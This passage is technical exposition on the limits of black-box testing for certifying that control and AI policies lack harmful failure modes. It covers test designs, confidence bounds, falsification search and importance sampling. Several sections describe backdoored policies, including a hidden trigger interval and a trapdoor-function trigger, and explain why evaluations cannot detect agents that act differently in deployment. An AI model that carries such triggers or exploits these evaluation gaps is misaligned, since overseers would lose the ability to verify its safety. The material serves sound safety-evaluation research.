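The simplest choice is a *fixed list*. If a deterministic policy passes from all 50 starts on a list, the testers have certified absence for those 50 starts. If they have tested only 30, chosen at random, without a failure, they can be 95% confident that at most three of the 50 are bad. These results don't extend to other starts unless somebody drew the list at random from a wider distribution. In that case the ordinary bound holds for a policy whose developers never saw the list, but stops holding once they use the results to choose between versions.

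A list of starting states is useful for comparing policies. Ankile and colleagues score every policy in a round from the same starts, so that no policy does better just because it got easier ones. They also alternate between the policies within a session, in case something in the lab changes.

*Random draws* from the deployment distribution support the ordinary bound without any assumption about the shape of the hazard set. But they can miss some classes of starting state by chance. Fifty draws have more than a one-in-three chance of missing a class that makes up 2% of use.

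*Stratified draws* prevent such gaps. The testers divide the starts into classes, or strata, and draw at random within each one. If each stratum has the same share of the tests as of use, the ordinary bound still holds. Suppose n strata are equally likely in use, and the testers draw one start from each. The chance that all n draws miss the hazard set is the product of the chances of missing it in each stratum. If the hazard set has total probability ε, that product is largest when the hazard is spread evenly over the strata, and it then equals (1 − ε)^n, the same as for unstratified random draws. The testers also get a separate bound for each stratum, but with only one draw per stratum these bounds are too weak to be of much use.

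A *space-filling design* spreads the starts as evenly as possible over a range. The simplest is a grid, and another is a Sobol sequence, which places each new point in a gap left by the earlier ones. Ankile and colleagues used Sobol starts because random draws gave a much noisier estimate of the average success rate at their sample sizes. With evenly spaced starts, testers can't miss a hazard set that is a single region wider than the spacing. In the motor example, eight starts spread evenly from −2 to 2 are enough to find the failure.

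Spacing the starting states evenly doesn't guarantee a useful upper confidence bound on the fraction of states that are hazardous. Suppose testers place a grid of 1,000 starts at a random position, and the hazardous states form narrow stripes with the same spacing as the grid. Either all the starts fall in the stripes or none do, so the grid gives no more information than one random start. If no trial shows harm, the guaranteed 95% confidence bound on the hazardous fraction is therefore 95%. Choosing one random start in each of the 1,000 grid cells would spread the starts almost as evenly and lower the bound to 0.3%.

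Stripes that match the grid are unlikely, and testers can reasonably argue that neighbouring starts behave alike, but this assumes that the system is smooth, which needs its own evidence. Weng and colleagues use a covering set, a collection of centre points such that every start in the range lies within a fixed distance of one of them. They draw their starts from these centre points, and the probability in their definition refers only to those points. Covering the range also takes many more points as the number of variables grows. Ten values for each of six variables make a million combinations.

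| Design | What a clean campaign bounds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The starts on the list | Everything else |
| Random draws from use | The failure rate in use | Rare classes, by chance |
| Stratified draws, in proportion to use | The failure rate in use, and the rate in each stratum | Small hazards within a stratum |
| Grid or other even spread | The width of a single hazardous region, along a grid | Narrow regions and patterns between the points |

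Testers can also use importance sampling, in which they draw starting states suspected of leading to failure more often than those states occur in use, then correct the estimate for the difference. The correction uses the ratio of D(s) to T(s), so it also requires every start that occurs in use to have some chance of appearing in the test.

### Starts that testers set directly

The starting states discussed so far are ones a tester could produce by using the system normally. In software and simulation, testers can also write an initial state directly into memory, and so reach states that normal runs seldom enter.

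In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2015) measured the benefit on a simple model of a computer that should keep secret data from influencing public data. Each test generates a random program and runs two copies of it that differ only in their secret values. If the public results differ, the computer has leaked a secret. The researchers planted bugs in the model and recorded how long random testing took to find each one.

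At first, every test began with an empty stack (the machine's working list of values) and a memory full of zeros. Some bugs appear only when the stack holds two return addresses, so the random program had to make two successful calls before it could reveal them. In the next version, each test began with arbitrary contents in the stack and memory, which Hriţcu and colleagues call a *quasi-initial state*. The average time to find a bug fell from 6.8 seconds to 1.5, and the time for the slowest bug fell from 52 seconds to 16. Slightly fewer tests ran per second, so the improvement came from the starting states.

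The drawback is that normal operation may never reach a quasi-initial state, so a failure from such a state may be a false alarm. Hriţcu and colleagues had no false alarms with their simple machine. For a more realistic one, they had to generate only states that met strict conditions shared by all reachable states. Working out those conditions requires knowing the system's internals, which a black-box tester doesn't.

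Unreachable starts also weaken the evidence from a clean campaign. If half of the test starts can't occur in use and the other half are distributed exactly as in use, each start that does occur is twice as likely in use as in the test. W is therefore 2, and the testers need twice as many trials. Leaving out some starts that do occur in use is a much worse mistake, because then there is no finite W.

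Testers can avoid unreachable states by restoring ones they have recorded. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *FailPoint-X*, a benchmark for robot policies that learn from human corrections. They let one policy run on simulated tasks until it failed, marked roughly when each failure began, and restarted trials from that moment. The simulator reproduced the recorded physical state exactly in all 10,368 restarts. However, the policy began each time with no queued actions and no record of its earlier observations, so the restart restored only the physical part of the state that the policy had reached.

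Li and colleagues restarted the unchanged policy three times from each of 240 such moments, and it completed the task in 22% of the trials. If every moment had offered the same chance of success, the policy would have failed all three times at about 113 of them. It did so at 154, so repeats from the same state were correlated here too. For their main comparisons, they calculate confidence intervals by resampling the ten groups of related tasks instead of the individual trials.

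### Valid and invalid starts

Automatically generated starting states can be physically impossible. A random generator may place two solid objects so that they overlap, and the simulator then throws them apart. Testers need a rule for discarding such states, and that rule changes which starting states the results apply to.

To measure how well policies did on ordinary tasks, Li and colleagues generated 500 starts, ten for each of 50 task configurations. They discarded a start if objects overlapped by more than 2 millimetres, if an object flew off at the beginning, or if the simulator reported a physics fault while the scene was settling. This left 437 starts. A further check replayed each start and ran the simulation briefly with the robot idle. It flagged another 51 as unstable, and no policy succeeded from any of those.

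The original policy succeeded from 43.9% of the 437 valid starts. Excluding the 51 unstable starts would raise its success rate to 49.7%, because it succeeded from none of them. Li and colleagues report the lower figure. They also fixed the validity check before running any policy on these starts and applied it to every policy, so they could not reclassify a failure as an invalid start after seeing the result.

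Discarding starts can also change the mix of tasks. While collecting failures for the benchmark, Li and colleagues ran the original policy 11,190 times and set aside 2,559 runs because the start was unstable. Nearly all of these were in simulated study rooms rather than kitchens, so the share of runs in study rooms fell from about 73% to 65%. Overlaps are probably most common when the generator puts objects close together, so a validity check may remove crowded scenes more often than tidy ones, even though real desks are often crowded.

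In the same collection, Li and colleagues checked for overlapping and ejected objects only among the failed runs, and excluded 46 of them. This did no harm, because they wanted a set of genuine failures. But a failure rate calculated this way would be too low, since invalid starts that ended in success would still count.

The check removed 63 of the 500 starts, or 12.6%. If a policy passed from all 437 of the others, and those were independent draws, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate from valid starts would be 0.7%. But if 12.6% of the starts in use were like the discarded ones, the testers would have no evidence about those starts and could claim only that the overall failure rate is below about 13%.

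## Could a cleverer black-box test certify absence?

In the test plans described so far, the tester chooses the starting states without looking at any results. A cleverer tester could use each result to choose the next starting state, record every run in full, and apply any statistical rule to the record. She still couldn't certify absence unless she knew something about the policy that she hadn't learned from the trials.

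### Two policies with the same record

In the motor example, the rule u = −3x brings the device back from every start between −0.9 and 0.9. Suppose a second program stores its first reading of x. If that reading is between 0.70000 and 0.70001, the program leaves the motor off, and the device reaches the harmful distance of 2 after about a second. From every other start, the program follows the original rule.

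If no trial begins in that narrow strip, the two programs produce identical records, so any rule for judging records gives both the same verdict. The rule either certifies both, which is wrong for the second program, or rejects both, even though the first is safe throughout the range.

Choosing each start based on earlier results doesn't change this. Every trial of the first program is clean, so the tester's plan takes her through a particular list of starts. If another program fails only from starts outside that list, she sees the same clean results, makes the same choices and never tries a start that triggers the failure.

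Choosing starts at random helps a little, because nobody can know beforehand which ones the tester will try. But suppose there are N possible starts and she runs n trials. Her chances of trying each start add up to at most n, so at least one start has a chance of n/N or less of being tried. If n is much smaller than N, a policy that fails only from that start will probably pass. To have a 95% chance of catching any given policy with a single hazardous start, she has to try at least 95% of the starts. If the starts vary along a continuous quantity, such as a gap, no finite number of trials is enough. If the policy acts partly at random, even trying every start once doesn't guarantee that she will see the failure.

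A similar limit applies to algorithmic stability, the property that a learning algorithm's output changes little when its training data changes slightly. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) finds that, when data is limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only certification method that is valid for every algorithm. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that behavioural tests can narrow a language model down only to a class of models that those tests can't distinguish.

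### A hidden block of failing codes

The program with the strip at 0.70000 looks contrived, but assuming only that the policy is simple doesn't help a tester much. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove this in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*.

They write each input as a code of b bits and treat the policy as a logic circuit of limited size, which outputs 1 for every code that leads to failure. For present purposes, each code is one initial state. The tester tries n codes, one after another, and then estimates how many of the 2^b codes fail. The theorem says that if

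n · (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(b−2)

then no tester can be sure of getting within M of the true number with probability 2/3 for every circuit of that size. The circuits only have to be large enough for a couple of comparisons between numbers.

Take codes of 40 bits, of which there are about 1.1 trillion, and let M be 500. The formula then covers every test of up to about 274 million trials. The proof runs as follows:

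1. Toss a coin. On heads, the policy never fails. On tails, pick a random place among the codes and make the policy fail on the 1,001 consecutive codes that begin there.
2. Consider a tester who makes no random choices. As long as every result is clean, her plan takes her through a fixed set of codes. Each code has a chance of about 1,001 in 1.1 trillion of lying in the failing block, so 274 million codes hit the block with a probability of at most about 1/4.
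3. A completely clean record therefore comes from the safe policy with probability 1/2, and from a failing policy with probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.
4. The tester gives the same estimate in both cases. If it is 500 or less, it is off by more than 500 when the true number is 1,001. If it is above 500, it is off by more than 500 when the true number is zero. So she is wrong with probability at least 3/8, and the theorem allows only 1/3.
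5. A tester who does make random choices is in effect picking one of these fixed plans at random, so on average she does no better than the best of them. Since she is wrong at least 3/8 of the time on average over the policies, there is some particular policy on which she is wrong at least that often. (Computer scientists call this step Yao's principle.)

The failing policy is very simple. It checks whether the code is at least some number a and at most a + 1,000. The generator control units in the 787 needed only one such comparison, between a counter and its limit. The only unknown in the policy is a, a 40-bit number, yet 274 million trials are not enough to find out whether such a block of failing codes exists, because a clean trial rules out at most 1,001 of the trillion places where the block could begin.

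The proof also shows that a clever plan gains little here. If the policy has a failing block, 274 million random draws hit it with probability 22%. The best possible plan for the same number of trials spaces them so that no two could hit the same block, and succeeds with probability 25%. A tester who knew that the failures formed one block of 1,001 codes could try every 1,001st code and be certain to find it within about 1.1 billion trials, but the tester would have to learn that from something other than the trials.

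At a millisecond per simulated trial, 274 million trials take about three days, so a test could reach the limit for 40-bit codes. But computers usually store a single position as a 64-bit number. For codes of that length and the same M, the theorem covers every test of up to 4.6 million billion trials, which would take about 146,000 years at the same speed. If the tester wants an exact count, M is zero and the block shrinks to a single code, so trying a quarter of all codes is not enough, whatever their length.

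These large numbers apply to very small hazards. The 1,001 codes make up less than a billionth of the total. For a block of 1% of the codes, the theorem covers only tests of up to 25 trials, so it doesn't conflict with the upper confidence bounds that a few hundred clean trials support. Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for neural networks but prove this one only for circuits.

### Knowledge that makes certification possible

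Wu and colleagues also describe a family of policies for which a handful of trials is enough. Each policy in the family looks at some fixed selection of the 40 bits and fails when the number of ones among them is odd. Testers know this but don't know which bits the policy selects. If it selects none, it never fails. If it selects any at all, it fails on exactly half of the codes. Twenty clean trials on random codes therefore leave a failing policy only about one chance in a million of having passed. (Forty chosen trials settle the question with certainty. In each, the tester sets one bit to 1 and all the others to 0, and the policy fails if that bit is in its selection.)

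Testing works for this family, even though it has over a trillion members, because none of them fails only rarely. So the number of possible policies isn't what makes certification hard.

Control systems can have helpful structure too. Suppose the motor's testers know that its program reacts only to the present position, with no memory or randomness, and that nothing else affects how the device moves. Then two runs that begin at the same moment can never cross, because if they were ever at the same position at the same time, they would move together from then on. The testers run one trial from −0.99 and one from 0.99, and both are clean. Every run that starts between these points stays between the two recorded runs, so the two trials certify absence for the whole range, for as long as the trials lasted. The argument fails for the program that stores its first reading, and the testers could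 not tell from the two trials that the program has a memory.

For average failure rates, testers need to know much less about the policy. Wu and colleagues consider a system that people will use in k environments, each with its own distribution of starts, and testers who want the failure rate in every one of them to within an accuracy a. If the environments have no starts in common, results from one contain no information about the others, and the number of trials has to grow in proportion to k. If the environments overlap, the testers can run one shared campaign. They draw starts from a common distribution and, for each environment, weight every result by how much more or less likely its start is there. The number of trials they need is then proportional to

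(1 + V) · log(k/r) / a²

where r is the risk of error they accept. The quantity 1 + V is the average squared weight in the worst environment, for the best choice of common distribution. Wu and colleagues call V the χ²-radius.

Suppose a thousand groups of users each draw their initial states evenly from a different half of all possible states. If the testers draw evenly from all possible states, every weight is either 2 or 0, and the average squared weight is 2. Ignoring constant factors, the shared campaign then takes about 500 times fewer trials than a thousand separate campaigns.

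The motor's testers might want its failure rate both for starts with a standard deviation of 0.25 and for starts with one of 0.5. If they draw from the wider distribution, the average squared weight is 1 for the wide starts and about 1.5 for the narrow ones, so they can estimate both rates from a single set of tests with few extra tests. Drawing from the narrower distribution instead makes the average squared weight infinite for the wide starts, so this method gives no guarantee about their failure rate.

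None of this requires the policy to be simple or smooth. But the result is only an average, accurate to within a, so it can't certify that a harmful mode is absent.

### How far off can an estimate of risk in use be?

Testers may not need to be certain that the harmful mode is absent if they can estimate how much harm the policy will do in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how large the error in such an estimate must be when testers draw n starts independently from the test distribution.

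The calculation compares a safe policy with one that behaves identically except when it starts in a hazard set. This set of initial states has probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in use. Every outcome has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the average loss inside the hazard set and outside it. The average losses of the two policies in use differ by at least δL. If harm is the only loss and every start in the hazard set leads to it, L is 1.

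Toss a coin to decide which policy the testers receive. With probability at least (1 − ε)^n, every draw misses the hazard set and the record doesn't depend on the policy. The testers' estimate is then nearer to the true value for one policy than for the other, and half of the time they have the other one. In that case they are off by at least half the difference, δL/2. Multiplying these together gives an average error of at least

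(1 − ε)^n · 1/2 · δL/2 = (δL/4)(1 − ε)^n

Since this is an average over the coin toss, the error for at least one of the two policies is this large on average, whatever formula the testers use. (Adding up the errors for the two policies directly, instead of asking which one the estimate is nearer to, doubles the bound.)

For the motor with narrow starts in testing and wide ones in use, ε is 6.3 in 100,000 and δ is 4.6%. If testers have either this motor or a device that never fails, then after 1,000 trials their estimated failure rate is off by at least 1.1 percentage points on average for at least one of the two. This bound falls to 0.6 points after 10,000 trials and is close to zero after 100,000, because by then testers would almost certainly have seen the motor fail. Their actual error could still be large, since they can't infer from a failure in testing how common such starts are in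 use. If ε is zero, as it can be with a fixed list of 50 saved starts, the bound stays at δL/4 however many trials they run.

The bound assumes that testers have no access to the deployment distribution, but sometimes they do. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. A manufacturer that knows about this owner can test the car in snow. If testers sample initial states from the deployment distribution, ε and δ are equal, and testing soon reveals a common hazard. With 300 trials, the lower bound on the error is then at most about 0.03 percentage points, whatever the hazard's probability.

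So the passive bound matters mainly when the tests don't match how the product is used. It still applies to a new product, which has no record of use to draw tests from, and to a product whose users change after testing.

### When the tester chooses every start

A tester who suspects that short gaps are dangerous can test them directly instead of waiting for a random draw. Srivastava covers such testers by constructing hazard sets that nobody can guess.

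The construction uses a hash function, which assigns every start a number between 0 and 1, and the hazard set consists of the starts whose number is below ε. The function is a polynomial with as many random coefficients as there are trials. A straight line has two coefficients, so one known point doesn't determine it. Similarly, the tester learns nothing about the next start's number from the numbers of the starts already tried. Each new trial therefore hits the hazard set with probability ε, however the tester picks it, and the probability that at least one of n trials hits it is at most nε.

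Scattering the hazard set like this also limits the harm it can do. Averaged over the random coefficients, it takes up a share ε of every distribution, including the one in use. The average losses of the safe and unsafe policies now differ by εL instead of δL, and the same kind of argument gives an average error of at least

(εL/4)(1 − nε)

This bound is much weaker than the passive one. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, an L of 1 and 1,000 trials, it guarantees only that the error is at least about 2 in 100,000. Always answering "zero" without running any trials would give an error of at most 1 in 10,000, on average over these policies. The bound therefore does not rule out a good estimate of the failure rate.

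However, the construction still prevents the tester from finding out whether the hazard exists. In the same example, the safe and unsafe policies produce identical records with probability at least 90%. In a widely used system, a rate of 1 in 10,000 can still mean many harms.

The calculation also assumes that use is spread across far more starting states than the tester can try. If people always started the system from the same state, she could learn how a deterministic policy behaves in use from a single trial from that state.

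### Rare histories and unreachable ones

Both of Srivastava's bounds shrink as the number of trials approaches 1/ε, so they apply to hazards that more testing would eventually find. Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* formalises the difference between rare initial states and those the tests never produce. Its setting is AI agents, where the whole history of an episode so far matters.

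Suppose the histories that lead to harm never arise in the evaluation, and nothing prevents the policy from behaving differently on those histories. An unsafe policy can then behave exactly like a safe one on every history the evaluation can produce. The two policies will have the same distribution of transcripts, however many episodes the evaluator runs.

Running more episodes helps, but if each episode reaches a harmful history with probability ε, the evaluator needs on the order of 1/ε episodes to observe one. Planning the episodes better helps only if it raises ε.

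Liu uses the term *bridge assumptions* for whatever connects the histories in the evaluation to those in use. Evaluators can test more histories, for example by including conversations of several hundred messages. They can restrict the policy's structure, for example by building in regular restarts, which the Patriot batteries lacked. They can also use trusted non-behavioural evidence, such as readings of the policy's internals. Srivastava shows that these readings can get round the limits on black-box tests if they are accurate enough.

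Each of these assumptions needs its own support. For example, the restart has to happen every time and clear everything that matters. Liu's result is that without any such assumption, behavioural tests support only claims about the distribution the evaluators sampled. It doesn't establish how likely any of these assumptions is to hold.

### Are real policies this irregular?

These impossibility results all concern the worst policy that the assumptions permit. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Engineers have good reasons to doubt that an ordinary motor program would switch off between 0.70000 and 0.70001. Physical systems often respond smoothly, so runs from neighbouring starts mostly end alike, and a run that starts near a hazard may come close to failing. In the motor example, the device returns much more slowly from 0.99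 than from 0.5, which suggests that an edge is nearby. Methods that search for failures use such clues.

The objection is sound against anyone who concludes that a hidden failure is likely. The two-policy argument doesn't establish how likely the second program is. But the reasons for thinking it unlikely have to come from outside the record, because a clean record fits both programs almost equally well. Under the original test distribution, a start falls in the strip about three times in ten million, so even 10,000 clean trials would barely change an assessor's odds against the second program. She held nearly all of her confidence before the trials, and she needs to be able to defend it.

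Software can change its behaviour abruptly even when the machine it controls behaves smoothly. A program can contain a comparison that nobody remembers, as the 787's did, and nothing in the aircraft's physical behaviour showed that the counter was approaching its limit.

The worst case also becomes realistic when somebody builds a policy to pass the tests. Srivastava gives a construction based on a *trapdoor one-way function*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input contains two long numbers, and the policy misbehaves when applying the function to the second number gives the first. A randomly chosen pair almost never matches. Somebody with the key can work out a matching second number for any first number, so the hazard probability can be almost zero in testing and 1 in use. This restores the large gap between testing and use that the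 scattered hazard sets couldn't produce.

It works only if the testers can't compute the function themselves. If they could, they would pick a second number, calculate the first from it, and trigger the harm immediately. It also relies on cryptographic assumptions that are standard but unproven. Still, it is a reason to treat a policy from an untrusted supplier differently from one that the testers' own colleagues trained, even if both have the same clean record.

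### What a cleverer test can save

When the claim is about a rate instead of absence, a better procedure can reduce the number of trials needed. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, proposes a sequential test for showing that an AI model succeeds at a dangerous task less often than some threshold. After each trial, the testers check whether the evidence is already strong enough to stop. If the model lacks the capability, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees.

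The saving can't come from the smallest failure-free campaigns, because a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate requires at least about 300 trials with no failures. The comparison is presumably with fixed plans that run more trials to allow for an occasional failure.

Many evaluations don't support even this weaker claim. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were based on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

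## What does directed search for failures add, and what does a failed search show?

A directed search uses what testers already know, including the results of earlier trials, to choose initial states that are more likely to lead to failure. Like random testing, it can't certify that a harmful mode is absent, but it often finds a failure in far fewer trials.

### Following the safety margin

Engineers call this kind of search *falsification*, because the aim is to disprove the claim that a system meets its safety requirement. Most methods calculate a *safety margin* for each trial, known in the literature as *robustness*, which measures how close the trial came to harm. A margin of zero or less means harm occurred. For the motor, the margin is 2 minus the greatest distance from zero that the device reaches during the trial.

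The usual procedure, as *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes it, is to keep changing the inputs in the direction that lowers the margin, in the hope that it eventually turns negative. A simple version for starting states has four steps:

1. Run a trial from any start and calculate the margin.
2. Try a start on either side and move to the one with the lower margin.
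3. Keep going in that direction, doubling the step each time, for as long as the margin falls.
4. Stop at the first harm, or when the budget runs out.

For the motor, beginning at 0.2 with a first step of 0.1, the search goes like this:

| Trial | Start | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.7 | Harm |

The directed search finds a failure on its sixth trial, whereas random draws from the test distribution would take about 16,000 trials on average. The search is quick because the margin shrinks steadily towards the edge of the hazard set, so every trial without a failure shows which direction to search next.

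However, a start at 1.7 is almost seven standard deviations from the centre, so the test distribution practically never produces it. To find more likely failures, the testers can work back towards the edge. Ten more trials, each started halfway between the farthest clean start and the nearest failing one so far, locate the edge to within 0.001.

The margin also helps when trials stop too soon. The 4-second trial started at 1.01 has a margin of 0.45, while the one started at 0.99 has a margin of 1.01, so a search that follows lower margins would next try starting points further out than 1.01.

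With more variables, the margin can have many low points, and a search that only moves downhill gets stuck in the first one it reaches. *Local Descent For Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)* (2018) therefore first searches the whole range at random for a promising run, then searches locally for the lowest margin among similar runs. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) instead fits a decision tree to the margins of earlier runs. The tree uses yes-or-no questions to divide the possible trials into regions, and the search concentrates on regions where the tree predicts a negative margin.

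### Failures without a warning

None of this helps with the program that switches the motor off when its first reading lies between 0.70000 and 0.70001. The margin is 1.301 from 0.699 and 1.299 from 0.701, exactly as for the original program. On both sides of the failing interval, the margin shrinks as the start moves away from zero, so following the slope leads past the interval. A search limited to starts between −0.9 and 0.9 would end at one of those limits and return a smallest margin of 1.1, which looks reassuring. The testers could hit the interval only by luck, and uniform random starts between the same limits would take about 180,000 trials on average.

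What testers measure can determine whether they see a warning. The Patriot battery's range gate drifted steadily as it ran. A search that used this drift to measure the margin before failure would have moved towards longer running times and soon found the failure, but a record of hits and misses would have given no warning during the first hours. For the 787, the only warning was the counter inside the control unit, which a black-box tester doesn't see.

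### Learning from weaker policies

When a trial gives only a pass or a fail, testers can learn from policies that fail more often. Suppose the motor's testers first run 1,000 trials with the weaker motor, whose basin ends at 0.5. About 46 trials fail, all from starts beyond 0.5, and a model fitted to these results would probably rate the outermost starts as the most dangerous. For the original motor, the testers then draw 1,000 possible starts from the test distribution, run a trial only from the outermost one, and repeat with a new batch. Each batch has about a 6% chance of containing a start beyond 1, so they find a failure after about 16 trials on average instead of 16,000. They still draw about 16,000 starts, but drawing a start takes almost no effort compared with running a trial.

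In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used this approach on two simulated tasks: driving a car without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid body upright. During training, they recorded each initial condition, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of initial conditions from the ordinary distribution, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

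The researchers could have searched for the single start with the highest predicted chance of failure, but that start may be hard to find, and the network's prediction for it may be wrong. Drawing new batches of starts keeps the choices varied.

| | Simulated car | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials to find a failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Trials with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in trials | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
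| Reduction in time, including training the predictor | 27-fold | 61-fold |

The trial counts are medians over five agents for each task. The humanoid agent trained for 300,000 episodes, and random testing would have needed more episodes than that for a 95% chance of seeing one failure.

Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of them had never failed, so the tests could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they chose an agent more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen from random tests.

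The predictor helps only if the weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues state this assumption, and it held well enough in their two tasks. It would not hold for a harmful mode that first appears at the end of training, or one that somebody plants in the finished policy.

### Failing starts with no failing neighbours nearby

Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing and Falsification with Dynamically Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained an adversary to find failures in a cruise controller that, like the motor, reacts in proportion to its error up to a fixed limit. The adversary drove the car in front and learned, by trial and error, to make the car behind come too close. To rule out absurd tests, they penalised it for breaking the speed limit or stopping on the motorway. After training, about 55% of episodes ended in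 a failure.

A later revision of the study examines whether failing starts come in groups. In one failing start, both cars had a speed of 12 and their front bumpers were 15 metres apart. Searching from there, the researchers found more failures at smaller and larger gaps and at lower and higher speeds of the front car. But some other failing starts had no failures at nearby values.

"Nearby" here means similar in learned *value*, not in gap and speed. Qin and colleagues compared the adversary's value for each start, which is its estimate of how much reward it will collect from there. Two starts can have similar values but very different gaps, or the reverse. The researchers also suggest that training may have stopped before these values were accurate. The result therefore doesn't establish that the cruise controller has isolated failing starts, but it does show that a search can miss some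 failures if it relies on them having similar values.

In the same revision, failures followed a more regular pattern in a simpler pursuit game on a 10-by-10 grid. Of the starts whose value was within 1 of a known failing start's value, 97% also failed, and all of those within 0.01 did.

### Importance sampling

A directed search finds failures much more often than they occur in use, so the share of its trials that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each failure.

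Let P(s) be the probability of start s under the ordinary distribution, the one that the claim is about. Let Q(s) be its probability under the *proposal*, the distribution from which the testers actually draw. A failure from s scores

w(s) = P(s) / Q(s)

and a clean trial scores zero. If the proposal makes a start a hundred times more likely than normal, a failure from that start counts for a hundredth. With p(s) as the chance of failure from s, the expected score of one trial is

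Σ Q(s) · w(s) · p(s) = Σ Q(s) · P(s)/Q(s) · p(s) = Σ P(s) · p(s)

The last expression is the ordinary failure rate. The average score is therefore an *unbiased* estimate of that rate, meaning it is right on average over many campaigns. This holds for any proposal the testers choose, as long as Q(s) is above zero for every start that can both occur and fail.

A search can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to estimate the failure rate. Suppose a search suggests that the motor fails beyond 1, and the testers draw half of their starts from the ordinary distribution and half from the part of it beyond 1. In 1,000 trials, about 500 fail, each with a weight of about 0.000127. The average score is close to the true failure rate of 0.000063, with a standard error of about 3%. The testers would need about 16 million ordinary draws to estimate the rate that precisely.

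The gain is smaller when the testers don't already know where the failures are. Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor to choose a proposal distribution, and counted the trials needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. This took 750 trials instead of 11,000 for the car (a 14-fold reduction) and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (34-fold). These reductions are far smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails.

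### A mixture of suspected and ordinary starts

Dietrich and colleagues turn such an estimate into an upper confidence bound. They first try to find the region where failures occur. They choose most of the trials using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untried starts and how uncertain each prediction is. This method favours starts near the predicted edge of the failure region and starts where the prediction is very uncertain. The remaining trials use random starts to keep the search from settling in one place. The researchers then enclose the predicted failures in a flat-sided shape, which they call the failure-prone set.

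For the measurement itself, they mix suspected and ordinary starts:

Q(s) = α · F(s) + (1 − α) · P(s)

Here F(s) is the distribution over the failure-prone set, and α is the share of trials that use it. The ordinary part limits the weights. Since Q(s) is never less than (1 − α) · P(s),

w(s) = P(s) / Q(s) ≤ 1 / (1 − α)

With α at 0.5, no failure can count for more than 2. Without this limit, one unlucky draw could dominate the whole estimate.

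Let Z be the average score over N trials, V the sample variance of the scores, and β the accepted risk of error. With confidence 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

Z + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7 · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)) · 1/(1 − α)

(This is the formula from the paper's proof. The statement of the theorem misplaces the square root, which should cover only the middle term.)

The first test case was the braking car, whose true failure rate is 0.00845. As the number of trials N grew, the gap between the weighted bound and the true rate shrank roughly as 1/N, while the gap for ordinary sampling shrank as about 1/√N. Changing α made little difference. The faster rate does not hold indefinitely, because the middle term of the formula shrinks only as 1/√N and eventually becomes the largest source of error. With a good proposal, however, the variance is so small that this happens only when N is very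 large.

The second case was a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, with 12 state variables. It had to stay within a height range during a 5-second flight. Dietrich and colleagues drew a million samples with α set to 0.15 and accepted a one-in-a-million risk of error. The true rate was about 0.0137, the weighted bound was 0.0138, and the ordinary bound was 0.0143.

The weighted bound is clearly closer, but few decisions would depend on the difference between 1.38% and 1.43%. Both systems also failed often enough that a thousand ordinary trials would produce about eight collisions in the first case and 14 failures in the second. The motor's hazard is over a hundred times rarer than either of these failures.

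The failure-prone set for the quadrotor also missed some failures. The estimate remained unbiased because the ordinary draws covered the starts that the set left out. DNV, which employs one of the researchers, says the difficulty in this case was finding failures without relying too heavily on an imperfect model. The low α reflects this, since 85% of the draws were ordinary.

### The bound when nothing fails

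Suppose 1,000 trials with α at 0.5 produce no failures. The average score and the variance are both zero, so only the last term of the formula remains. At 95% confidence it is

7 · ln(40) / (3 · 999) · 2 ≈ 1.7%

A thousand clean trials from the ordinary distribution give a bound of 0.3%. The directed campaign gives a weaker bound, almost six times as high, even though the testers put half their effort into the starts they considered most dangerous. With α at 0.9, the campaign's bound would be 8.6%.

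Part of this loss is unavoidable. If the hazard lies outside the failure-prone set, only the 500 or so ordinary draws could have hit it, and 500 trials without a failure give a bound of 0.6%. The limit on the weights gives the same figure, because no start is more than twice as likely in use as in the mixture. The rest of the loss comes from the formula, which has to hold for every possible pattern of scores and is loose when they are all zero, so testers who see no failures can use the 0.6% bound instead.

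The last term also doesn't depend on the results, so with 1,000 trials and α at 0.5 the formula never gives less than 1.7%. In the motor example with 500 failures, the testers would have an excellent estimate of 0.000063 but only a guaranteed bound of 1.7%.

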